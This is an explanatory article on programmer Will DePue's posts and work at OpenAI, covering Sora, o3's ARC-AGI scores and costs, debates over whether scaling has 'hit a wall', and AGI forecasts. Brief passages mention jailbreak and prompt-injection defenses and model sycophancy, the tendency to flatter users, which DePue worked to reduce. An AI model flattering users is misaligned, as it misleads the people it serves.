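# Will Depue's public posts on AGI, scaling and safety inside AI labs

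## Who is Will Depue, and why are his posts read?

Will DePue (also spelled Depue; @willdepue on X) is an American programmer and AI researcher. He joined OpenAI in mid-2023 and had left by June 2026. There he helped build Sora, a model that generates video, worked on several of the models behind ChatGPT, and started a small research team with two colleagues.

People outside the field will probably first see Will DePue's name on a post of a sentence or two. He posts short jokes and flat assertions about AI on X, and other people copy them into longer arguments about how fast AI is improving and how AI companies behave. One joke from late 2024, about the claim that AI progress had "hit a wall", spread well beyond his own followers. People often quote his posts without giving the date or saying what he was working on at the time. Both affect how seriously to take a post, and his job changed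 several times.

### Early projects

The fullest source for DePue's career is his personal page, where he lists his jobs and projects. Few of the figures he gives there have been independently checked.

His first substantial business was DeepResearch, an analytics service for Discord, a chat platform used by many online communities. In 2021 he began downloading message data from Discord servers and drawing graphs of who talked to whom. He and three friends turned his script into a product that could draw such a graph almost live, even for communities of half a million members. Commsor, which makes software for online communities, offered to buy the company less than six months after it was incorporated, and the deal closed in February 2022, while DePue was a university student. He puts the price at seven figures and says he had raised no outside money. He writes in one place that the service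 analysed 36 million users in its first six months and in another that it tracked 2.5 million, and he does not explain how the two numbers relate.

Three projects from 2023 made him known among AI programmers. He started WebGPT because he wanted a task that would force him to learn how the technology worked. A GPT model takes a stretch of text, breaks it into small units called tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. WebGPT does that calculation inside an ordinary web browser, using an interface that gives web pages access to the computer's graphics chip. DePue wrote it in under two weeks, in roughly 1,500 lines of JavaScript. In Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*, a profile from 2024, he credits the researcher Andrej Karpathy with teaching him about transformers, the network design that GPT models use. (OpenAI has used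 the names WebGPT and "deep research" for systems of its own, which have nothing to do with his.)

WebGPT runs a finished model and does no training. Somebody else had already done the pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. The small model in the browser and the early models behind ChatGPT share a basic design. Much of the gap in ability between them comes from scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and a larger model. Some of DePue's best-known posts discuss whether scaling will keep improving models.

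The Alexandria Index was a set of free embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so a computer can search by meaning instead of by matching words. DePue says the first release covered every research paper on the preprint server arXiv, with over 4 million items, 600 million tokens and 3.07 billion "vector dimensions". That is about 770 numbers and 150 tokens per item. A paper runs to thousands of tokens, so the embeddings probably represent titles and abstracts. Analytics India Magazine reported that he announced a companion project for religious texts in June 2023.

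In the same month he built a working computer inside Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. Figma had just added variables and conditional rules to its prototyping tools. DePue realised that together they could probably carry out any computation, given enough memory, and stayed up until six in the morning to be the first to build a computer with them. The machine had no practical use but was very easy to share. It had 512 bits of working memory, 16 bytes for its program, 16 possible instructions and a speed of ten steps a second.

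An older version of the page, which still gives DePue's job as video generation at OpenAI, lists many things he made in a week or less, including an interactive guide to chess engines that drew more than two million hits. He describes another, a service for deleting former partners from photographs, as "Somewhat joke project, somewhat not". Many of his posts on AI could be described the same way.

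### At OpenAI

DePue gives no exact date for joining OpenAI, but an Analytics India Magazine profile from about the end of May or June 2024 puts his arrival 11 months earlier, which means June or July 2023, within weeks of the Figma computer. He joined through the company's residency, a programme for people from outside the field. He said on a podcast that he had first texted more or less everyone he knew.

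His first work there was on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. He also worked on evals, which are tests of a model's abilities, and on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose.

By early 2024 he was on the Sora team. Sora, which OpenAI showed to the public that February, turns a written description into a short video. DePue's own samples show some of what the work involved. For one, he took a generated clip of a car driving up a mountain road, partly scrambled it with random noise, and had the model rebuild it with a new instruction, such as changing the setting to a jungle. The car kept its path while its surroundings changed. For another, he used the same footage of a mountain biker at the beginning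 and end of a clip and had Sora generate the middle, so that the video looped perfectly. On the older page he writes that he "contributed" to Sora; on the newer one he calls himself a "core contributor" to both Sora and its successor, Sora 2. OpenAI presented Sora as both a tool for making films and a step towards simulating the world, and DePue has connected it to larger hopes for AI.

From about October 2024 he also worked with OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He lists o3, o4-mini, some versions of 4o, and both the thinking and non-thinking variants of GPT-5. This work was post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or reasoner. In a common post-training method, the model writes several answers to a question, and a second model, called a reward model, scores them according to what people are likely to prefer.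 Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. DePue writes that much of his effort went into the "RM performance" of the reasoning models, where RM almost certainly means reward model, and that weakness in this area had long held back their use in ChatGPT.

Raising one score can lower another. DePue says his team had to improve a model's intelligence, safety, proper use of tools and appeal to the median user together. He adds that users love emojis and, unfortunately, sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter them. He led work on OpenAI's response to sycophancy and says he is probably proudest of that work.

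He also contributed to o3's performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and test whether an AI can learn a new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions differ, and a puzzle score does not show which of them a system meets.

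DePue then took what he calls a "long break", which probably lasted months rather than a year, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and he was back by the autumn. He returned to start a team with Troy and Eric Luhman, who had worked with him on Sora. The team's stated aim was to pursue a long-shot route to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

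He was on the team for less than a year. His page says that he has left OpenAI "after nearly 3 years" and is taking another long break. Counting from the summer of 2023, that puts his exit in the spring or early summer of 2026 and means that his figure includes the months he spent away. There were many conspicuous exits from the company in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) cites a count of 14 departing executives. DePue was not an executive, and his notice does not give a grievance as a reason for leaving or present his departure as a protest.

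### How a post travels

DePue's followers on X include researchers at OpenAI and its competitors, who answer his posts, argue with them or repost them with comments. Newsletter writers copy out the livelier exchanges. The most important of these writers for DePue's posts is Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long weekly newsletter on AI reprints posts with their replies and adds his own judgement. The newsletter also appears on the forum LessWrong, where people quote it. A post from two years ago may be easier to find in one of these copies than on X, and the copy also preserves his critics' replies.

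Zvi warns that because he writes quickly, he often corrects posts after publication, and the version on his website may be more accurate than the one he emailed. Readers can also misunderstand a post. In October 2025 one writer posted that GPT-5 had helped to find solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had searched the literature for existing solutions, but many readers thought the post meant that GPT-5 had discovered the proofs. The writer deleted it after complaints, so anyone looking for it now has to rely on what other people wrote about it. In *AI #139*, Zvi thought the wording was technically correct but admitted that it could have been clearer.

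There are also small differences in wording. Telecomlive's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model is starting a new* quotes DePue's post about his return as giving the new team "a small, but significant, chance" of leading to ASI. On his own page, the chance is "very small, but significant". He may have edited one of the versions himself, and neither contains a number, but the word "very" matters for judging how confident he was.

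News sites are less direct sources. In 2024, Analytics India Magazine reported that DePue was "possibly joining" the robotics company 1X, linked to another person's post on X, and explained why he was "probably" moving. His page lists no job at 1X, and a few months after the article he was working on o3 at OpenAI.

Posts reach policy readers the same way. In late 2024, amid reports that new models had improved less than their makers had hoped, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, covered the dispute in its newsletter. Its evidence for the other side included a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that read "there is no wall". The post gave no data, but it came to represent OpenAI's position in a policy debate.

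### What a lab employee's post can show

These posts are worth reading closely because the people who write them have seen things that the public has not. DePue says that while o3 was still in training, a colleague sent him a chart of its ARC-AGI scores and asked him not to show it to anyone. He remembers scores of about 75% and then 88%, which agree with those ARC Prize later published. For a time, he knew something important about the state of AI that outside experts could only guess at, and anything he posted in that period might have reflected it.

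But a reader at the time could not have told, because an employee with a striking unpublished result and one who is merely in a good mood can write the same cheerful sentence, and the first is not free to explain the difference. DePue runs into this limit even on his own page, where he breaks off his account of the sycophancy work with "I wish I could share more". An employee also risks little by vaguely hinting that things are going well, but could lose his job for hinting that a large training run has disappointed, so the posts that reach the public probably lean towards optimism even if every one of them is sincere.

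OpenAI's staff also have a financial reason to promote AI. The company pays them partly in equity, whose value depends on what investors believe about the future of AI. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI as having effectively become a commercial enterprise, and eWeek reported that by 2026 it was preparing for a possible public offering. DePue does not say on his page whether he holds equity, and it would be unfair to treat his opinions as salesmanship for that reason alone. He criticizes fairly freely, writing for example that everyone inside OpenAI misjudged how much the ARC-AGI result would matter to people outside.

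Sometimes the link to money is more direct. In December 2024 another OpenAI employee, Vahid Kazemi, claimed in a post that the company had already achieved AGI. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, pointed out that the claim came right after news that OpenAI had removed AGI from the terms of its deal with Microsoft. Under the original terms, reaching AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Outsiders could not know whether Kazemi had the contract in mind, and Al-Sibai called the business implications unclear. Still, OpenAI had a financial stake in the term, so an employee's loose use of it could not be quite as innocent as a professor's.

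DePue has first-hand knowledge of video models and post-training, but he lists no work on pretraining large language models. When he writes about the returns to making those models bigger, he is probably passing on what he picked up from colleagues. That is better information than most commentators have, but readers shouldn't mistake it for a report from someone who ran the experiments.

Since leaving OpenAI, he can no longer see its unpublished results, and what he remembers of them goes out of date within months. He also has less to fear from an employer, although duties of confidentiality usually continue after a job ends, and he may have kept any shares he held. A post from November 2024, when he was working on o3, therefore reflects quite different knowledge and incentives from one written in the second half of 2026.

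## What has he said about scaling and the claim that it has hit a wall?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest AI companies, which had bet billions of dollars on scaling, were getting less than they had hoped from bigger models. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) reported that some OpenAI employees doubted that Orion, the company's next flagship, would improve on its predecessor as much as earlier flagships had. Bloomberg reported that Orion had disappointed, especially at coding, as had Google's latest Gemini model, and that Anthropic was holding back a large model because the improvement was too small to justify the cost.

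OpenAI had also tried training Orion on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. According to anonymous employees cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, this made Orion too similar to its predecessors.

The most damaging comment came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes him as perhaps the most influential proponent of scaling, so people could not easily dismiss him as a habitual doubter. The same article says the AI critic Gary Marcus coined the phrase "hitting a wall" in March 2022. People at the labs had therefore heard it before, and a much better model, GPT-4, had followed a year later.

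Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he saw no evidence of levelling off but added that progress could stop at any time. Sam Altman posted "There is no wall." DePue, by then working on OpenAI's reasoning models, joked, "Scaling has hit a wall, and that wall is 100% evaluation saturation."

A copy of the exchange from that week attributes the post to Depue. A forum commenter who quoted it at about the same time said only that Altman had replied to "an OpenAI engineer", and wrote "eval" where the other copy has "evaluation". The copy that names Depue also includes a reply from Altman ("You are an underrated tweeter"), so the attribution looks secure, though the exact wording seems uncertain. Another user then asked about ARC-AGI, on which language models were still doing badly. Altman replied by asking whether the user believed, in his heart, that OpenAI had solved it.

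### The joke as an argument

The "100%" in the post is a test's maximum score. DePue was suggesting that scores had stopped rising because the models had reached that maximum. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) treat a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart, and note that governments use benchmarks to make decisions about AI.

If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before and the first scores 50%, its successors score 75%, 87.5%, about 94% and about 97%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about three, although the error rate halves each time. Going from 90% to 95% looks like a small step on a chart, but a user will run into half as many errors.

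High scores are also hard to interpret. On a test of 100 questions, luck can easily move a score near 90% by three points in either direction, so a five-point lead may be due to chance. Some tests also have errors in their answer keys, which puts the real maximum below 100%. Nat McAleese of OpenAI made this point in December 2024 about o3's score of 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, saying that nobody knew how high a perfect model would score.

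Some evidence supported DePue. By late 2024 the leading models were scoring above 90% on GSM8K and MATH, two standard tests of mathematics. The research group Epoch AI attributed these scores partly to contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions. Scores this high leave little room to show further progress, but contamination can also make earlier progress look greater than it was.

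Taken literally, though, the post was wrong. In the same month Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, and no leading model solved more than 2% of them. Models also had plenty of room to improve on ARC-AGI. Saturation cannot explain why a bigger model does only slightly better on a hard test, which was the complaint about Orion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the wall was real in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less than their predecessors on challenging benchmarks. But he thought the claim was false in a larger sense, because companies could now also scale the computing power a model uses while it answers (quoted in Willison, 2024).

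Nor does saturation say anything about cost. Researchers usually describe the returns to pretraining with a formula of this kind:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the computing power used in training. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computing power is used. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times the computing power. In this example scaling is working exactly as predicted and has not hit a wall, but an investor could still reasonably decide that the next step was too expensive.

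People who argued about the wall often meant different things by it. It could mean that the formula had stopped holding, that companies were no longer increasing computing power as fast as before, or that a lower loss was no longer making models noticeably more useful. The newspapers mostly had evidence of the third. DePue's joke counters that claim only for tests on which models were already close to a perfect score.

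### How o3 solved the puzzles

The question to Altman about ARC-AGI was a good one, and DePue was better placed than most to answer it. According to the undated account on his personal page, he had started an internal chat channel "sometime around October" to work on adding the benchmark's public training puzzles to OpenAI's reinforcement learning data. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, and ARC-AGI suits it well because a computer can check the answers.

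Nobody had much time or computing power for a new run. A colleague put the puzzles in as text only, and the score rose almost immediately to about 45%. The group then added them to the data for o3's main training run and "pretty much forgot about it". Later Rhythm Garg, who was testing how o3 performed with a lot of computing power per question, sent DePue the secret chart showing about 75%. DePue writes that the score was 88% when the model finished training.

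He thinks the 45% was many times the best score at the time. That is true only in comparison with ordinary language models such as GPT-4o, which scored 5%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, notes that simple programs that searched through possible rules by brute force had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that by December 2024 a large combination of entries to its own competition could reach 81% on a private set. Among general models, though, o3 was the first to score this high.

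DePue and ARC Prize also differ on how 75% became 88%. He says the score rose as training went on. ARC Prize reported 75.7% and 87.5% for the same o3 system, which made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher. Attempts averaged roughly 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the extra points came from more attempts rather than longer ones. An unfinished version of o3 may well have reached 75% at its most expensive setting, as he says. He may also have merged two memories, since his figures are so close to the published pair.

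On his page, he puts the final score three points above the "AGI" score (his quotation marks). That score, 85%, was the threshold for ARC Prize's main cash prize, which also required an efficient, open-source system. ARC Prize said repeatedly that passing would not prove AGI, and it did not think o3 was AGI. The test had only 100 puzzles, so a three-point margin could also be due to chance.

### Did training on the puzzles explain it?

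Soon after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, critics noticed in ARC Prize's report that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. Marcus said this raised serious questions about the result. OpenAI's staff replied that a training set is meant for training, and François Chollet, who created the benchmark, agreed on this point. The 100 puzzles behind the headline score were not in the public set, so o3 could not have memorised them from it.

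The stronger complaint was that OpenAI had made the result sound more accidental than it was. Garg wrote in December 2024 that the team "wasn't thinking about arc when training o3" and saw it as one of many useful tests. He also said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that nobody had tuned the finished model for them. DePue's later account supports the second statement but fits badly with the first, since he describes a channel set up for adding ARC puzzles. Perhaps most of the o3 team did ignore the puzzles, but at least a few people had worked on ARC directly, and an outsider who read only the public replies would not have known that.

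How much the puzzles helped is unclear, because ARC Prize had no version of that model trained without them. Its later tests, reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), come closest to a comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had not been directly trained on the puzzles, although it had probably been exposed to some of them indirectly. It scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, well below the earlier model's 75.7%. But OpenAI had also changed the model, tuned it for chat and given it less computing power per question, so nobody can attribute the drop to any one cause.

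Grid size may also explain part of o3's jump. Mike Bober-Irizar found that language models do worse on ARC puzzles as the grids get larger, while people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. If earlier models failed because they lost track of the grid, o3 may have crossed a threshold in reading the puzzles and not only in reasoning about them, and the chart would show a leap in either case.

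ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough, but its conclusion fits poorly with DePue's post. It argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to this score, and that repeating the approach of 2019 to 2023 with bigger models and more data was not enough. On this view, o3 was evidence both that AI was still improving fast and that the old kind of scaling was no longer enough.

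The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but harder rules. When it was released in March 2025, scores fell. o3 got 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium, while ARC Prize expected a smart person to get at least 95%. So o3 had saturated the earlier version without gaining a general ability to solve puzzles of that kind. But these results are more than a year and a half old, and OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

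### What the score cost

DePue writes that many people gave OpenAI "flak" because o3 supposedly cost $3,000 a puzzle, a price they thought made the result meaningless. He says that figure is wrong, but doesn't give another, and calls the complaint "really dumb".

The $3,000 figure probably came from multiplying the estimate for the cheaper setting, which Willison recorded as $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The expensive setting used about 172 times as much computing power, which gives about $2,900 a puzzle. But OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so any price had to be a guess based on another product. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, which raised the estimate roughly tenfold. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price, which lowered the estimate to $4,560 a puzzle. These are all estimates of what a customer would have paid. OpenAI's own cost of running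 the model may have been much lower, so DePue could be right about the $3,000, but he gives readers no way to check.

His main argument, which does not depend on the number, is that AI advances when researchers push for the best possible performance regardless of cost, and that efficiency follows. He says GPT-3 and GPT-4 were enormously expensive in their time, but two years later a laptop could run something equally good. ARC Prize expected o3's performance to become cheaper too. At the time, it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle, while o3 cost around $27 even at the cheaper setting, but it advised readers to plan for this to change fairly quickly.

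This is a reasonable answer to the objection that an expensive result does not count, but a weaker one to the question of how long the spending can continue. Between the two settings, o3's error rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, so it took about 170 times the computing power to nearly halve it. As DePue's joke implies, looking only at the 12 extra points underrates that gain. But another halving at the same rate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a puzzle at ARC Prize's latest prices. Efficiency can lower the price of a given score without reducing how many times more computing power each further halving takes. Altman himself remarked that December on how strange it would be to buy "marginally more performance for exponentially more money".

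### Scaling since 2024

In February 2025, Marcus (2025) opened *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* by quoting Altman's "There is no wall." Marcus had argued for nearly three years that the gains from adding data and parameters would run out, and that adding more would not stop models from inventing facts. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month, and many users were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the reception added to doubts about scaling inside AI companies as well as outside them.

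OpenAI's models kept improving, but mostly through changes in training rather than bigger models. The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the gains came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. If that is right, the reporters of November 2024 had found a real problem at OpenAI, and were wrong only if they took it to mean that AI as a whole was about to stall. DePue was working on the kind of training behind those gains, which may be why he found the pessimism funny.

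Reinforcement learning may also require steep increases in computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare doing more reinforcement learning before release with letting a model reason longer each time it answers. He found that a gain that takes 100 times as much computing power at the answering stage typically takes 10,000 times as much in training. Companies could manage increases of that size at first because they had started from almost nothing, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Further gains would then come mainly from longer reasoning, which customers would pay for with every question.

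This is the best case against reading o3 as proof that scaling was fine, and it does not rely on any test being too easy. But it has weaknesses. Companies can train new models on the good answers that compute-heavy reasoning produces, so some of the compute used for answering leads to a lasting improvement. Public scores also rarely allow a clean comparison, because several things usually change between one model and the next.

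Pretraining, meanwhile, has recovered. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the formula above, steady growth in computing power should make loss fall more and more slowly as it nears the floor. A speed-up of this size is very hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit in 2024.

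Loss is also a better measure than most for this dispute, because it has no maximum score of 100%. But the figures cover one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss does not measure how much more a model can do for users. Since the standard formula predicts a slowdown, the speed-up probably means that OpenAI found better methods or data as well as more computing power. Ord's estimate could still hold, because it concerns reinforcement learning, which would not scale any better if pretraining became more efficient.

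## How near does he think AGI is, and by what route?

DePue's first major project at OpenAI was Sora, a video model meant to do more than make films. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which he wrote with twelve co-authors on the Sora team, argues that bigger video models could become simulators of the physical world. OpenAI calls a video model a world simulator if it has learned how scenes and objects behave as well as how they look.

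### Learning physics from video

To train Sora, OpenAI compressed each video clip into a much smaller set of numbers and cut the result into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time. Sora uses these patches the way a language model uses tokens. The researchers added random noise to the patches, and the model learned to predict the clean originals from the noisy patches and a written description of the clip. To make a new video, Sora starts with patches of pure noise and cleans them up to fit the user's description. A separate network then turns the patches back into pixels.

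Suppose a clip shows a dog walking behind a parked car. A model will restore the patches where the dog reappears better if it has kept track of the dog's colour, size and speed. Nobody has to program in a rule that hidden objects still exist, because a model that behaves as if they do makes fewer errors. With more computing power, it can pick up more such regularities. The paper doesn't spell out this mechanism, but its argument needs something like it.

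As evidence, OpenAI generated videos from the same prompts and starting noise at different stages of training, and their quality improved markedly with the computing power used in training. In the best samples, people and objects moved consistently through space as the camera turned, and often remained after being hidden from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora drew the game's world and controlled the player in a basic way. OpenAI had not built in anything specifically to handle objects or three-dimensional space, and attributed these abilities purely to scale.

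This showed that more computing power made video look better. But OpenAI left out the details of the model and gave no figures for how quickly physical errors became rarer as computing power increased. The argument depends on those figures, because a model might keep getting better at lighting and texture long after it had stopped getting better at physics.

A video can look realistic even when its physics is wrong. Training rewards the model for matching its footage, so it barely penalizes an absurd event that changes only a few pixels. Sora's developers admitted that it could not properly show glass shattering, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article about Sora's launch, describes a clip of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup. The liquid churns convincingly, but the cup's rim rises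 out of the waves after the camera has already moved past it.

Continuing a scene is also different from predicting what would happen if somebody intervened in it. A robot about to pull a plate from the bottom of a stack needs to predict the result, but videos rarely show people doing this. Minecraft is the best counterexample in the report, since Sora had to connect a player's actions with changes in the world. But Sora generated those actions itself, in a game with fairly simple rules.

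Nineteen months later, the team reported progress on physics in OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The team said that when a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway in earlier models, but bounced off the backboard in Sora 2. They compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and thought Sora 2 might be the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Language models took about four years to get from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5, so video would be catching up quickly if the comparison holds, but the team offered no measurements to support it.

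It also wrote that Sora 2's mistakes often looked like mistakes by the person it was simulating. A good simulator should produce some gymnasts who stumble, but this explanation can be used to excuse almost any failure unless someone checks whether the stumble obeys the laws of motion.

DePue signed the 2024 report and appears in the research credits for Sora 2, so he presumably accepted that larger video models simulate the world better. That is a much smaller claim than saying video leads to AGI, a term the report never uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, his colleagues Bill Peebles, Thomas Dimson and Rohan Sahai went further, discussing simulators that might one day run scientific experiments. DePue was not a guest, so their predictions can't be attributed to him.

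Even a perfect simulator would not be AGI in the sense of AI that can do most intellectual work. Someone would still have to build that AI, though the simulator might be a good place to train it. The Sora team had roughly this use in mind when it called such systems critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the decision as part of wider cuts to side projects that used a lot of server capacity, and notes that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept working on video. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same news, adds that OpenAI moved the resources to products for businesses and programmers and ended a planned partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion.

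In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional tool for film-makers. Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research, had founded the company a few months earlier with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The two sides had not agreed terms, and 杨 reports that it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Without them, the start-up would have to train its own model.

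None of this refutes the argument about world simulators. OpenAI seems to have closed Sora because it wanted the computing power for other things, and nothing in these reports suggests that larger video models had stopped improving. But a company that thought video was the shortest route to AGI would probably have cut something else first. If the revival goes ahead, it will mainly test whether studios want to pay for the videos.

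### A "very small, but significant" chance

DePue had moved away from video well before then, and in autumn 2025 he started the new team with Troy and Eric Luhman. Both brothers also co-authored the 2024 report, and DePue says they led the work on Sora 2's audio.

He was optimistic about the conventional route to AGI. On his page, he calls the number of easy improvements left in post-training "truly ridiculous". He also writes that the average sceptic treated ARC-AGI as proof that AGI wasn't coming, while almost everyone in OpenAI research dismissed the test as trivially solvable. But he left post-training for what he called an "incredibly high-risk bet" with "a very small, but significant, chance of leading to ASI".

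This sounds like a forecast, but he committed himself to very little. He thought the chance was above zero and large enough to justify the time of a few good researchers. That second condition is easy to meet when the prize is enormous. If a project costs c, succeeds with probability p and is worth V if it succeeds, it is worth trying on average when

p × V > c

ASI would be so valuable that the bet might still look sensible whether p, the chance of success, were 5% or 0.1%. DePue gave no number, and either would fit "very small, but significant". The version in Telecomlive lacks the "very", so he may not have had a firm figure in mind. The calculation also leaves out the harm ASI could do, which would count against the bet if the team had no good way to control what it built.

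He gave no date either. His sentence concerns the chance that one project would work, so he could have written it whether he expected other researchers to reach ASI by 2028 or thought it was fifty years away. His overall odds of reaching ASI could be far higher. Someone who thought that scaling and post-training would probably succeed might be especially willing to spend a year on something stranger, since plenty of other people were already working on the obvious approach.

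Depue did not name a method. Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team* quotes him as wanting to keep the team "tight" while staying open to "high-slope" researchers and engineers (people who improve quickly) who wanted to make progress in "uncharted territory". All three founders had worked on Sora, so the bet may have involved video or simulated worlds. But they could equally have wanted a change, and OpenAI had already explored those areas fairly well, which makes them a weaker fit for "uncharted territory".

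DePue does not mention how the bet went in his departure notice. If the bet failed, that would not show he was wrong, because he had said failure was by far the most likely result.

### The "Fiverr eval"

He was more concrete about what AI could already do. On 1 April 2025 he gave an interview about OpenAI's new image generator, which huge numbers of people were using to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Will Depue on the Ghibli explosion, the Fiverr eval* (2025) summarises his favourite way of judging such a model, which is to look at Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services such as logo design, and count how many of those services the model can now do. He thought it could do most of them.

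This test has two advantages over a fixed exam. People pay for the services on Fiverr, so a high score would show that AI can do work of practical value. Sellers also keep changing what they offer. If AI makes simple logos worthless, designers will move on to work it can't do, and the test will get harder without anyone writing new questions. Saturation, which DePue joked about in November 2024, would then be less of a problem.

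But he described it loosely, and seems never to have meant it as a formal measurement. Fiverr's sellers also offer programming, translation and voice recording, which an image generator cannot do, so "most" is only plausible for the visual services. Counting listings gives too much weight to categories with many listings but few customers. Listings are also only advertisements. Producing a picture is the most visible part of the job, but the seller may also have to work out what a vague client wants, make three rounds of changes and deliver files that a printer can use.

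*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is a stricter version of the same idea. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects.

DePue had said "most" only six months earlier. He was talking about an image generator, while the index covers agents doing many kinds of project, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a gap this wide suggests that judging from a list of services which ones AI could do greatly overstates how often a client would accept the result.

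By November 2026, Anthropic had reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the best score from 13 months earlier. The failure rate had fallen less sharply, from 97.5% to 58.7%, so a client who gave the model a typical project would still, more often than not, get something worse than a professional's work. Even if DePue's remark was too generous as a description of April 2025, it was a good guide to the direction of progress.

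He expected the next big improvement in image generation to come from a change in how people use it. According to TBPN Digest, he imagined models that know a user well enough to suggest or make things before the user asks. He was also "extremely worried" about students, because he thought those who used AI actively would pull far ahead while the rest fell behind. Both predictions concern tools much like the ones he already had and don't depend on AGI arriving soon.

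### Asking the staff

In June 2026 Depue proposed that AI labs poll their employees on when AI will automate their work, and Jack Clark of Anthropic replied. Readers of X hear mostly from the employees who enjoy posting, and a poll would include the others. It would also replace hints with numerical forecasts that people could check later.

Anthropic published something similar that October. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of American adults. The researchers said they included staff because staff build and use the most advanced AI every day, and so show how the people closest to the technology see its future. The timing is not evidence that DePue's post prompted the survey.

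PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains how the survey worked. In August 2026, 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, and the polling company Morning Consult put most of the same questions to 10,980 adults on an online panel. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were asked to consider only what was technically possible, not whether anyone would use AI for the task.

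| By 2030 | US respondents | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | Over half |

(The figures for people's own work cover only the Americans who had jobs.)

The averages for working hours differ by more than they seem to. If AI did a share f of someone's work without supervision, that person could produce 1/(1 − f) times as much in the same time, which is about 1.4 times as much at 28% and four times as much at 75%. Real gains would be smaller because people have to check the AI's work. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for Americans and 17.1% for employees.

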